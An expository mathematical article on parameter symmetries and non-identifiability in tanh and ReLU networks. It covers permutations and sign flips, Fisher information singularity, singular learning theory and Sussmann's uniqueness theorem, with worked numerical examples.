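# Non-identifiability and parameter symmetries in multilayer neural networks

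## Weights, functions and when one determines the other

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases, which training adjusts until the formula fits a set of data. These numbers determine a mathematical function that turns each input into an output. Many different settings of the numbers give exactly the same function, so even someone who knew the network's output for every possible input could not tell which setting produced it. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Much of it comes from parameter symmetries, which are rules for changing the weights without changing the function.

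Two trained networks can differ in every weight and still compute the same function, so comparing them weight by weight can mislead. Much of classical statistics assumes a single best setting of the weights with a well-behaved neighbourhood around it, and neural networks violate that assumption in several ways.

### The network as a formula

A feedforward network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ σ(bᵢ·x + cᵢ), with i running from 1 to h.

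Each of the h terms in the sum is a hidden unit. Unit i multiplies the input x by its incoming weights bᵢ, adds its bias cᵢ, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The outgoing weight aᵢ scales the result, and the output bias d shifts the total. With one input and one output, the network has 3h + 1 weights and biases. Here "parameter" means the full list of weights and biases, written w, not a single entry. A parameter is therefore a point in a space with one dimension for each weight or bias.

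The two most important activation functions here are tanh and ReLU. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z), rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is zero for negative z and equals z for positive z. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The oddness of tanh and this scaling property of ReLU each produce a different parameter symmetry.

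A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next. Write x⁽⁰⁾ for the input. Hidden layer k then computes

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = σ(W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ᵏ⁾), for k = 1, …, L,

where W⁽ᵏ⁾ is a matrix of weights, c⁽ᵏ⁾ is a vector of biases, and σ acts on each entry separately. The output is W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾x⁽ᴸ⁾ + c⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, with no activation function at the end. For L = 1 this is the earlier formula again: the rows of W⁽¹⁾ are the bᵢ, the entries of W⁽²⁾ are the aᵢ, and c⁽²⁾ is d. An architecture fixes the number of layers, their widths and the activation function, and leaves only w free.

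### Equivalence classes and identifiability

For a given architecture, the realization map sends each parameter w to the function it computes. The functional equivalence class of w is the set of all parameters of that architecture that compute the same function as w. These terms follow Farrugia-Roberts (2023), *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls the same set a fiber, a term from geometry. Two parameters are equivalent only if their functions agree on every input, not just on the training data. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that networks of different sizes can also compute the same function, as in pruning and model compression. Their parameters still belong to different equivalence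 classes, because each class is defined within one architecture.

In statistics, a model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. No network with two or more hidden units in a layer meets this definition, because reordering the units changes the parameter w but not the function. Researchers therefore ask only whether the function determines the parameter up to a stated list of changes that preserve the function. The standard list contains reorderings of the units within a layer, along with sign flips for tanh networks or positive rescalings for ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, call a parameter identifiable when every other parameter with the same function is related to it by reorderings and positive rescalings.

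That definition applies to one parameter at a time. Zhao and colleagues define identifiability for a whole model, and require the listed symmetries to account for every fiber. The ordinary tanh network does not meet this stricter definition, because when a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The definition for individual parameters is more informative, since an architecture can have both identifiable and non-identifiable ones.

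The word "symmetry" is sometimes used more loosely, for transformations that preserve the training loss but not the function. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on inner products between outputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss. The word can also refer to transformations that preserve the outputs only on a particular batch of data. Below, it means a transformation that preserves the function on all inputs.

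### Global symmetry, special redundancy and approximate flatness

Discussions of "flat directions" in networks often run together three different things. A network with two tanh units and no biases is enough to separate them:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x).

Exchanging (a₁, b₁) with (a₂, b₂) swaps the two terms of the sum and leaves f unchanged. This holds for all parameter values, so the exchange is a global symmetry, a single rule that acts on the entire parameter space. For typical weights, no continuous path of equivalent parameters joins the two orderings.

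Now suppose that b₁ = b₂ = b. The function becomes (a₁ + a₂) tanh(bx), which depends on the outgoing weights only through their sum. Adding any amount t to a₁ and subtracting it from a₂ leaves f unchanged, so the equivalence class contains a line. This shift is not a symmetry of the whole parameter space, because it preserves f only when b₁ and b₂ are equal and the two units are redundant.

Approximate flatness is easy to mistake for either of these. Keep b₁ = b₂ = b, let both outgoing weights equal a, and push the incoming weights apart, to b + t and b − t. One term grows as the other shrinks, and to first order in t the changes cancel. What remains is a change in the output of about

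−2at²x² tanh(bx)(1 − tanh²(bx)).

With a, b and x all equal to 1, a push of 0.1 lowers the output from 1.5232 to 1.5168, a drop of 0.0064. A push of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.000064, so the direction is nearly flat for small pushes but not exactly flat. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) uses this same two-unit network and describes both the shift in outgoing weights and the push in incoming weights as leaving the output unchanged. This is exact for the outgoing weights but holds only to first order for the incoming ones. *Dead Directions* (2026) makes the same distinction for trained networks in general, separating directions that leave the loss unchanged from those that change it only at high order.

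A second source of approximate flatness is probably more common in practice. If b₁ and b₂ are close but not equal, moving weight from a₁ to a₂ changes the function only slightly. More generally, changes that leave the function fixed at a redundant parameter have little effect on it at nearby parameters.

### Generic parameters and exceptional ones

If the pair (b₁, b₂) is a point in a square, the pairs with b₁ = b₂ form a diagonal line. A point chosen uniformly at random from the square has probability zero of landing on this line, because a line has no area. Mathematicians say that such a set has measure zero, and call a property generic if it holds everywhere outside a set of measure zero. Some mathematicians instead call a property generic if it holds on an open dense set, which comes arbitrarily close to every point in the square and contains a small disc around each of its own points.

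In tanh networks with one hidden layer, the parameter vectors with redundant units form a set of zero volume. But learning does not pick parameters at random, and it may favour these because they are parsimonious solutions, as Farrugia-Roberts (2023) points out in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*. Training may also end near such a vector without reaching it exactly. The nearby vectors compute nearly the same function, and they fill a region of positive volume.

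Arguments that assume non-identifiable parameters have measure zero need care in deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar prove that nearly every ReLU architecture has an open set of identifiable parameters. They also construct open sets of non-identifiable parameters in which no unit is removable. Both kinds of set have positive measure, so randomly drawn parameters can land in either.

### Adding noise to make a statistical model

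So far f is a deterministic function. To bring in probability, suppose that the observed output is y = f(x, w) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance 1 in each of the M output coordinates. The density of y is then

p(y|x, w) = (2π)^(−M/2) exp(−½‖y − f(x, w)‖²).

Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, take this as their basic model. Let q(x) be the distribution of the inputs and q(y|x) the true distribution of outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model,

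K(w) = E[log q(y|x) − log p(y|x, w)],

averages over inputs and outputs drawn from the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when model and truth agree. The true parameter set W₀ consists of all w with K(w) = 0. This set is non-empty exactly when the network can represent the truth, a condition that statisticians call realisability.

Suppose it holds, so that the truth is the model at some parameter w₀, and write Δ(x) = f(x, w₀) − f(x, w). Since y = f(x, w₀) + ε, the difference of log densities is

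½‖Δ(x) + ε‖² − ½‖ε‖² = ½‖Δ(x)‖² + Δ(x)·ε.

The noise has mean zero whatever the input, so the last term averages to zero. What is left is

K(w) = ½ E‖f(x, w) − f(x, w₀)‖²,

half the mean squared difference between the two functions. If inputs can fall anywhere and f is continuous, K(w) = 0 forces the two functions to agree everywhere, and W₀ is precisely the functional equivalence class of w₀. If the inputs cover only part of the space, W₀ can be larger, because it also admits networks that differ only where no input ever falls. In neither case is W₀ the set of parameters that fit a finite training sample perfectly. K(w) refers to the whole distribution.

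### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes in the parameter alter the model's distribution. Its entry in row i and column j is

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E[∂ᵢ log p(y|x, w) · ∂ⱼ log p(y|x, w)],

where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th weight or bias. The usual convention, which *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) follows, draws y from the model at w. Murfet and colleagues draw it from the truth instead, and the two versions coincide on W₀.

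For the Gaussian model, ∂ᵢ log p is the inner product of the noise with ∂ᵢf. The noise coordinates are independent with variance 1, so averaging over them gives

I(w)ᵢⱼ = E⟨∂ᵢf(x, w), ∂ⱼf(x, w)⟩.

Only the derivatives of the network function remain. To see when the matrix is singular, meaning not invertible, take any direction v in parameter space and compute

vᵀI(w)v = E‖Σᵢ vᵢ ∂ᵢf(x, w)‖².

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it is zero only if Σᵢ vᵢ ∂ᵢf(x, w) is zero for essentially every input that can occur. Because I(w) has no negative eigenvalues, it is singular exactly when some non-zero v makes the left-hand side zero. Therefore I(w) is singular if and only if the derivatives of f with respect to the parameters are linearly dependent as functions of x. Qiu and colleagues prove this in essentially the same way.

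In the two-unit tanh network with equal units, the derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are the same function, and so are those with respect to b₁ and b₂. The four-row matrix therefore has rank at most two. One zero eigenvalue corresponds to shifting outgoing weight from one unit to the other, which leaves the network's function exactly unchanged. Another corresponds to pushing the incoming weights in opposite directions, which leaves the function unchanged only to first order. Distinguishing the two cases requires the higher-order terms of K(w).

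*Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) reviews measurements on real networks in which most eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix are near zero and a few are very large. A small eigenvalue is not zero, so such a spectrum does not by itself establish an exact symmetry.

Discrete and continuous global symmetries affect the matrix differently. Qiu and colleagues observe that reordering units, a discrete symmetry, makes the matrix singular only at special parameters, such as those the reordering leaves fixed. Rescaling a ReLU unit, a continuous symmetry, moves the parameter along a curve on which f is constant, so the derivative of f along that curve is zero. Murfet and colleagues show that this makes the matrix singular at every parameter of a ReLU network where at least one hidden unit has a non-zero weight or bias.

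### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if it is identifiable in the strict one-to-one sense and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. Near a true parameter w₀ of a smooth model,

K(w) ≈ ½(w − w₀)ᵀI(w₀)(w − w₀).

In a regular model, K is therefore shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. In a singular model, the set of lowest points W₀ may extend along curves or surfaces, which can cross at singular points, where W₀ is not a smooth manifold. The learning coefficient governs how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks. It is half the number of parameters in a regular model and can be smaller in a singular one.

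Chatterjee and Sudijono compare the two kinds of model. Let s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the logistic function. Logistic regression, s(bx + c), has an invertible matrix as long as x varies. Adding an outgoing weight and an output bias turns it into a network with one hidden unit, d + a·s(bx + c). This network is the constant function ½ when a = 1 and b = c = d = 0, and also when a = 0 and d = ½, for any b and c. The matrix is also not invertible at b = 0, because the derivatives with respect to a and d are both constant in x and hence linearly dependent.

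They also prove that this difference affects what a model can learn. If x carries any information about the mean of y, the best-fitting network always beats the best constant prediction, under mild conditions on the architecture and the inputs. A smooth model that is identifiable at a constant function, both locally and globally, lacks this guarantee, because for some non-constant relationship its best fit is that constant. Non-identifiability is therefore necessary for the guarantee among smooth models of this kind, but it is not sufficient. For example, writing the slope of a linear regression as the sum of two numbers makes the model non-identifiable but adds no new functions. In the one-unit network, a and d create the redundancy and also enlarge the set of functions, and the fit improves because the set is larger.

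## Permuting hidden units and flipping their signs

For almost every parameter of a tanh network with one hidden layer, two operations generate the whole functional equivalence class. The first exchanges two hidden units along with all their weights. The second flips the signs of a single unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight.

Write the weights of unit i as uᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ), so that the unit adds the term aᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ) to the output. Exchanging uᵢ and uⱼ changes only the order of the terms in the sum. This works for any activation function, provided that all units in the layer share it. Flipping replaces uᵢ by −uᵢ, and it depends on tanh being odd:

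(−aᵢ) tanh(−bᵢ·x − cᵢ) = aᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ).

The network f(x) = 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2) has two hidden units, which compute tanh(2) ≈ 0.9640 and tanh(1) ≈ 0.7616 at x = 1.

| Setting | u₁ | u₂ | Terms at x = 1 | Output with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 1) | (−1, 3, −2) | 1.9281 − 0.7616 | 1.6665 |
| Units exchanged | (−1, 3, −2) | (2, 1, 1) | −0.7616 + 1.9281 | 1.6665 |
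| First unit flipped | (−2, −1, −1) | (−1, 3, −2) | 1.9281 − 0.7616 | 1.6665 |
| Exchanged, then both flipped | (1, −3, 2) | (−2, −1, −1) | −0.7616 + 1.9281 | 1.6665 |

The same agreement holds at every other x. Two orders and four choices of sign give eight settings, which are not close together. Exchanging the two units moves the parameter a distance of 6.63, and flipping the first unit moves it 4.90.

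The logistic function s is not odd, but it satisfies s(−z) = 1 − s(z). Hence

a·s(z) = a − a·s(−z).

Flipping a logistic unit therefore leaves a constant a, which the output bias absorbs by changing from d to d + a. With a = 2 and z = 1, the original term is 2 × 0.7311 = 1.4621. The flipped term is −2 × 0.2689 = −0.5379, and adding 2 to the bias restores 1.4621.

### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, a unit's outgoing weights are incoming weights for the next layer, so a change in one layer needs a matching change in the next. Let Qₖ be a matrix with a single non-zero entry, either 1 or −1, in each row and column. Multiplying the outputs of layer k by Qₖ reorders them and flips some of their signs. Both moves together take the form

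W⁽ᵏ⁾ → Qₖ W⁽ᵏ⁾ Qₖ₋₁ᵀ and c⁽ᵏ⁾ → Qₖ c⁽ᵏ⁾,

where Q₀ and Q_{L+1} are identity matrices, because the network's inputs and outputs must keep their order and sign.

To check this, suppose that the outputs of layer k − 1 have changed from x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ to Qₖ₋₁x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The product Qₖ₋₁ᵀQₖ₋₁ is the identity, so layer k now computes

tanh(Qₖ(W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ᵏ⁾)) = Qₖ tanh(W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + c⁽ᵏ⁾) = Qₖx⁽ᵏ⁾.

The change passes from layer to layer in this way until the output weights cancel it. The middle step is the only one that involves the activation function. Zhao and colleagues state more generally that if σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for some group of matrices g and corresponding matrices ρ(g), then applying g before the activation and the inverse of ρ(g) after it is a symmetry.

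Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, write the rule for sign flips alone one weight at a time. A weight ω from unit v to unit u becomes s_u ω s_v, where s_u and s_v are −1 for flipped units and 1 for the rest. If both units flip, the weight keeps its value. The rule also covers connections that skip layers. In logistic networks, flipping a unit also requires adding each of its old outgoing weights to the bias of the next-layer unit that received it.

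### Counting the copies

A layer of h tanh units has h! orders and 2ʰ choices of sign, which gives 2ʰ·h! equivalent weight settings. With 10 units this is 1,024 × 3,628,800 = 3,715,891,200. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, give this formula and multiply the counts of separate layers. Two layers of 10 units have about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ settings, while a single layer of 20 has about 2.6 × 10²⁴, because permutations only reorder units within a layer. Logistic layers have the same count as tanh layers. ReLU layers have the h! orders but no sign flips.

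The tanh moves preserve the sum of the squared weights and biases. All eight settings of the two-unit example lie at distance 4.5 from the origin. Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) observed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* that, in general, all copies of an optimal parameter lie on one sphere. Weight decay, a training penalty proportional to the sum of squares, therefore penalises every copy equally. The logistic flip changes the next layer's bias, so it does not generally preserve this sum.

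Chen and Hecht-Nielsen (1991), in *On the geometry of feedforward neural network weight spaces*, showed that the average distance between copies on a sphere of finite size goes to zero as the number of weights grows. This can only mean the distance between neighbouring copies, because two copies drawn at random stay far apart. Their random signs make their inner product zero on average, apart from the contribution of the output biases.

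The notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) reports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that having so many copies of the optimum helps explain why training from different starting points leads to networks that behave alike. The number of copies alone is weak support for this, because a poor local minimum with no special symmetry has just as many copies as a good one. The symmetries therefore do not improve the odds of finding the good one.

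### Are there any other symmetries?

Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for such symmetries in 1990, in *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces*, and asked whether there are any besides exchanges and flips. Chen and colleagues proved that exchanges and flips generate all the analytic symmetries of multilayer tanh networks. Farrugia-Roberts notes that Rüger and Ossen extended the result to other sigmoidal activation functions in 1997.

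A map is analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point. If an analytic map agrees with a particular exchange or flip on any ball of parameters, however small, the two agree everywhere. An analytic map therefore cannot change one part of the parameter space and leave the rest fixed.

Without that condition the theorem is false. For example, one rule adds 1 to a₁ and subtracts 1 from a₂ whenever b₁ = b₂ and c₁ = c₂, and leaves all other parameters unchanged. The rule is reversible and preserves the function at every parameter, so it is a symmetry, but no combination of exchanges and flips reproduces it. It is also discontinuous, since it moves a parameter with two matching units while leaving arbitrarily close neighbours in place. Requiring symmetries to be analytic excludes such rules, but the extra equivalent parameters still exist. The theorem describes transformations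 of the whole parameter space. It does not settle whether two given parameters with the same function must be related by exchanges and flips, a question that Sussmann's theorem answers for one hidden layer.

### Choosing one representative

The biases of one hidden layer can be treated as a point (c₁, …, cₕ). Exchanging units i and j reflects this point in the mirror cᵢ = cⱼ, flipping unit i reflects it in the mirror cᵢ = 0, and exchanging i and j while flipping both reflects it in the mirror cᵢ = −cⱼ. Together these mirrors cut the space of biases into 2ʰ·h! identical wedges. With two units, they cut the plane into eight wedges of 45 degrees. Chen and colleagues identified the full group as a product of Weyl groups, which are finite groups generated by reflections, with one factor for each hidden layer. They used this structure to find wedge-shaped and cone-shaped regions that contain a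 copy of every parameter but fill only a tiny fraction of the space.

Rüger and Ossen's procedure, which Farrugia-Roberts summarises, amounts to moving each parameter into one such wedge:

1. Flip every hidden unit whose bias is negative.
2. Sort the units in each hidden layer by bias, smallest first.

In the two-unit example, (−1, 3, −2) becomes (1, −3, 2), and the sorted result is (2, 1, 1), (1, −3, 2). All eight settings lead to this representative.

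The procedure fails when equivalent parameters differ by more than exchanges and flips. Units (2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1) together compute 5 tanh(x + 1), and so do (4, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). All the biases are already positive and equal, so the procedure leaves the outgoing weights unchanged and the two equivalent networks still have different parameters. Farrugia-Roberts fixes this for one hidden layer by merging or zeroing redundant units before choosing signs and order. Ties and zero biases cause a smaller problem. If two different units have the same bias after flipping, sorting by bias does not order them, and a zero bias does not determine a sign. Farrugia-Roberts sorts by incoming weight instead and uses the bias to break ties.

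*Symmetries of Neural Networks* also requires nearby parameters to have nearby representatives. Sorting by bias does not meet this requirement. For example, if the units are (2, 1, 1.00) and (1, −3, 1.01), raising the first bias to 1.02 reverses their order. The representative moves by about 5.8, although the parameter moved by only 0.02. Sorted weights are therefore a poor basis for measuring how far apart two networks are.

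Training could in principle search only one wedge. Reed and Marks report one test of this, with simulated annealing on the two-input XOR problem, where the restriction cut search time by about half. They see little use for the restriction in gradient descent, since all the regions are alike and a hard boundary could create new poor local minima. Gradient descent can cross between the wedges above, although Reed and Marks state that it naturally stays in the region where it starts. At a point where two biases are equal but the units' other weights differ, the loss usually has different slopes in the two biases, so one can overtake the other.

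### Where the copies meet

Exchanging units i and j leaves w fixed exactly when uᵢ = uⱼ. Flipping the signs of unit i leaves w fixed only when uᵢ = 0, meaning that all the unit's weights and its bias are zero. Exchanging units i and j and flipping both leaves w fixed when uᵢ = −uⱼ.

As w approaches such a fixed set, w and its mirror image converge. They coincide on the set, so there are fewer distinct copies there. If both units in a two-unit network are (2, 1, 1), exchanges and flips produce only four settings instead of eight. The functional equivalence class is nevertheless larger, because the units are redundant and outgoing weight can move from one to the other. Units can also be redundant when w is not fixed. For example, (2, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1) are redundant together, but exchanging them changes w.

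Gradient descent cannot leave a fixed set once it is exactly on it. Let g be an exchange or a flip, and let L be the loss, so that L(gw) = L(w). Because g preserves lengths and angles, differentiating gives

∇L(gw) = g∇L(w).

If gw = w, then ∇L(w) = g∇L(w), so the gradient points along the set of weights that g fixes, and training that starts in this set stays in it. For example, two units that start with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, which is one reason to begin training from random weights. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proved that symmetries create such invariant sets whatever the data and the loss. For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved that every set that is invariant for all data and losses comes from a symmetry.

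Training may also be drawn towards a fixed set from outside it. Ziyin proved in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* that strong weight decay or strong gradient noise can have this effect for any mirror symmetry of the loss. The loss is the same at a small distance t on either side of the mirror, so moving off the mirror can lower the loss at most in proportion to t². The weight-decay penalty also rises in proportion to t², and if its coefficient is large enough, this rise outweighs any fall in the loss.

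### Symmetries from relations of the activation function

Sign flips are one instance of a general principle due to Vlačić and Bölcskei. They define an affine symmetry of an activation function ρ as a relation

Σₛ αₛ ρ(βₛt + γₛ) = ζ for all t,

with finitely many terms and a constant ζ. They also require that no smaller selection of the terms already satisfies such a relation. For tanh, the relation is tanh(t) + tanh(−t) = 0, and for the logistic function it is s(t) + s(−t) = 1.

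Each relation is a recipe for rewriting a network. Solve it for one of its terms:

ρ(β₁t + γ₁) = (ζ − Σₛ≥₂ αₛ ρ(βₛt + γₛ)) / α₁.

The units on the right can replace the unit on the left wherever it occurs. If the replaced unit had outgoing weight ω, the new units get outgoing weights −αₛω/α₁, and the next bias increases by ζω/α₁. For tanh, this reproduces the sign flip, and for the logistic function, it reproduces the shift in the next bias. Exchanging units requires no such relation, because it only relabels them.

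Other activation functions allow stranger substitutions. The clipped ReLU, ρ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), satisfies

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1).

At t = 0.8 the right-hand side is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. One unit can therefore split into two, and repeating the step produces infinitely many networks of growing width with the same function. The relation also creates new equivalences at fixed width. Solving it for ρ(2t − 1) shows that

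ρ(2t) + 3ρ(2t − 1) = 6ρ(t) − 2ρ(2t).

Both sides are two-unit networks, yet no exchange or sign flip turns one into the other.

By a lemma of Sussmann, the only affine symmetries of tanh are the one given by its oddness and the trivial one, in which a term cancels against itself. This does not settle the multilayer case, because two multilayer networks might compute the same function even when no relation within a single layer explains why. A network is regular if every unit contributes to the output and no affine symmetry can be used to reduce the number of units. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that substitutions account for every pair of regular networks with the same function if and only if no non-trivial regular network outputs zero for every input.

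Tanh passes this test at any depth, while ReLU and clipped ReLU fail it. For both of the latter, Vlačić and Bölcskei construct multilayer networks that output zero everywhere and that no affine symmetry can reduce. Activation functions more complicated than tanh can also pass. For any list of two or more non-zero coefficients α₀, …, αₙ, they construct an activation function that passes the test and satisfies Σₖ αₖσ(t + k) = ζ for some constant ζ.

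## When a tanh network's function determines its weights

Exactly eight settings of a two-unit tanh network compute the function 0.5 + 2 tanh(x + 1) − tanh(3x − 2), all related by exchanges and sign flips of the hidden units. A theorem in Héctor Sussmann's *Uniqueness of the Weights for Minimal Feedforward Nets with a Given Input-Output Map* (1992), which covers networks with one hidden tanh layer and a single output, implies that there are no others.

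### Sussmann's theorem

The theorem concerns parameters without redundant units. In the notation used here, which Farrugia-Roberts shares, a parameter is reducible if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- aᵢ = 0 for some unit i;
- bᵢ = 0 for some unit i;
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) for some i ≠ j;
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = −(bⱼ, cⱼ) for some i ≠ j.

Every other parameter is irreducible. Sussmann proved that if two irreducible parameters compute the same function, then they have the same number of hidden units, and some combination of exchanges and sign flips turns one into the other.

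A reducible parameter is never minimal, because each of the four conditions makes it possible to remove a unit without changing the function. A unit with aᵢ = 0 contributes nothing. A unit with bᵢ = 0 contributes the constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ), which the output bias can absorb. If units i and j have the same incoming weights and biases up to sign, unit i can be merged into unit j, whose outgoing weight becomes aᵢ + aⱼ if the signs agree and aⱼ − aᵢ if they are opposite.

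The converse, that every irreducible parameter is minimal, follows from the theorem. Suppose an irreducible parameter with h units had the same function as some smaller network. Removing redundant units from the smaller network one at a time would give an irreducible parameter with the same function and fewer than h units, contradicting the theorem. Irreducibility and minimality are therefore equivalent for these networks. This is useful because checking irreducibility takes only a few comparisons between weights, while checking minimality directly means ruling out every smaller network.

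Reducible parameters have measure zero, so almost every parameter is irreducible. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) also check in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* that every exchange or flip moves an irreducible parameter to a different point. The functional equivalence class of an irreducible parameter therefore has exactly 2ʰ·h! members.

### Why tanh units are linearly independent

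The proof rests on a lemma. Suppose that no bᵢ is zero and that no two pairs (bᵢ, cᵢ) agree up to sign. Then the constant 1 and the functions tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ) are linearly independent, which means that

κ₀ + Σᵢ κᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ) = 0 for all x

only if every coefficient κ is zero. This is Sussmann's lemma on the affine symmetries of tanh in another form.

Take one input first, and flip signs so that every bᵢ is positive. The shortest proof lets x be a complex number. Since tanh(z) = sinh(z)/cosh(z), it becomes infinite where cosh(z) = 0, at the points z = iπ(k + ½) for every integer k. These points are its poles. Unit i therefore has poles at

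x = −cᵢ/bᵢ + iπ(k + ½)/bᵢ,

which form a vertical ladder in the complex plane with rungs π/bᵢ apart.

A sum that vanishes for all real x also vanishes for complex x, so it has no poles, and the poles of its terms must cancel. Units whose poles lie on the same vertical line share the value of cᵢ/bᵢ, so their bᵢ must all differ, or two units would have the same bᵢ and cᵢ. The unit with the largest bᵢ has a pole at height π/(2bᵢ), closer to the real axis than any pole of the others on that line. No other term has a pole there to cancel it, so the unit's coefficient must be zero. The same argument removes the remaining units one at a time until only κ₀ is left, which must then be zero too. Vlačić and Bölcskei use essentially this argument for the single-layer case.

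The poles also give the weights. In the example, the pole nearest the real axis is about 0.667 + 0.524i. Its height gives b = π/(2 × 0.524) ≈ 3, and its horizontal position gives c = −3 × 0.667 ≈ −2. Near a pole p, the function behaves like (a/b)/(x − p). Here a/b is −1/3, so a = −1. Choosing b = −3 instead gives c = 2 and a = 1, which is the same unit with its signs flipped.

There is also a proof that stays with real numbers. For large positive z,

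tanh(z) = 1 − 2e⁻²ᶻ + 2e⁻⁴ᶻ − …

As x grows, each unit approaches its limit at a rate set by its bᵢ, and the unit with the smallest bᵢ is the slowest. If only one unit has the smallest value, no other unit can cancel its tail, so its coefficient must be zero. If several units share the smallest value b, their leading terms can cancel, so the argument needs the later terms e⁻²ⁿᵇˣ. For infinitely many n, no unit with a larger bᵢ contributes to this term, so the tied units must satisfy Σ κᵢ exp(−2ncᵢ) = 0. When n is large, the unit with the smallest cᵢ dominates this sum, so its coefficient must be zero.

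With several inputs, it is enough to consider inputs along a straight line, provided that different units remain different on that line. For example, two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and zero biases both become tanh(t) along the direction (1, 1), but along (1, 2) they become tanh(t) and tanh(2t). Each pair of units rules out only a few hyperplanes of directions, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so a suitable direction always exists.

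Bioli and colleagues prove a stronger lemma, in which the independent functions also include the derivatives of tanh and their products with powers of x. The lemma covers the derivatives of f with respect to the weights and biases. The derivative is tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ) for aᵢ, aᵢ tanh′(bᵢx + cᵢ) for cᵢ, and aᵢx tanh′(bᵢx + cᵢ) for bᵢ. These derivatives are therefore linearly independent at an irreducible parameter, and if the inputs cover some open set, the Fisher information matrix is invertible at that parameter. Bioli and colleagues credit Kenji Fukumizu with proving in 1996 that the matrix is invertible exactly at the irreducible parameters.

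### From independence to matching units

Now let two irreducible parameters compute the same function, and mark the weights of the second with primes. Subtracting one function from the other gives

(d − d′) + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ) − Σⱼ a′ⱼ tanh(b′ⱼ·x + c′ⱼ) = 0.

Within each network, no two units agree up to sign. A unit of one network can therefore agree up to sign with at most one unit of the other, which we call its partner. If unit i had no partner, its term would stand alone in the sum with coefficient aᵢ. The lemma would then give aᵢ = 0, which contradicts irreducibility. So every unit has a partner, and h = h′.

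We flip the partners where necessary so that their incoming weights and biases match exactly. Each pair of terms then combines into (aᵢ − a′ⱼ) tanh(bᵢ·x + cᵢ), and the lemma gives aᵢ = a′ⱼ and d = d′. After the flips, the two parameters differ only in the order of their units.

The argument also works for networks with several outputs, where aᵢ becomes a vector and the lemma applies to each output separately. It extends to the logistic function because s(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), so a linear change of weights turns any logistic network into a tanh network.

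### Other activation functions

The matching step requires only that tanh is odd and that its shifted and scaled copies are linearly independent. Albertini and Sontag call the second requirement the independence property in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*. It requires the constant 1 and the functions σ(bᵢx + cᵢ) to be linearly independent whenever the bᵢ are non-zero and no two pairs (bᵢ, cᵢ) are equal up to sign. Any odd activation function with this property can replace tanh in Sussmann's theorem. Albertini, Sontag and Maillot published such an extension for feedforward networks in 1993.

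The property is easier to establish when the units have no biases. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, consider odd activation functions with infinitely many non-zero derivatives at zero. Suppose that Σ κᵢσ(bᵢx) = 0, with all the bᵢ positive and different. Differentiating n times at x = 0 gives

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) · Σ κᵢbᵢⁿ = 0.

The sum on the left must be zero for infinitely many n. For large n, the term with the largest bᵢ dominates the sum, so the coefficient of that unit must be zero. The argument uses no complex numbers. It fails for polynomials because their derivatives are zero beyond some order. The conclusion is also false for polynomials, since if σ(x) = x³, the unit σ(2x) equals 8σ(x).

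Both papers are about recurrent networks, which feed their units' outputs back in as inputs at the next time step. Exchanges and flips are again the only ambiguity for generic weights. The first paper lets the network start in any state, so it also requires that any two starting states can be distinguished by some sequence of inputs. Otherwise, the same weights could behave identically from two different starting states.

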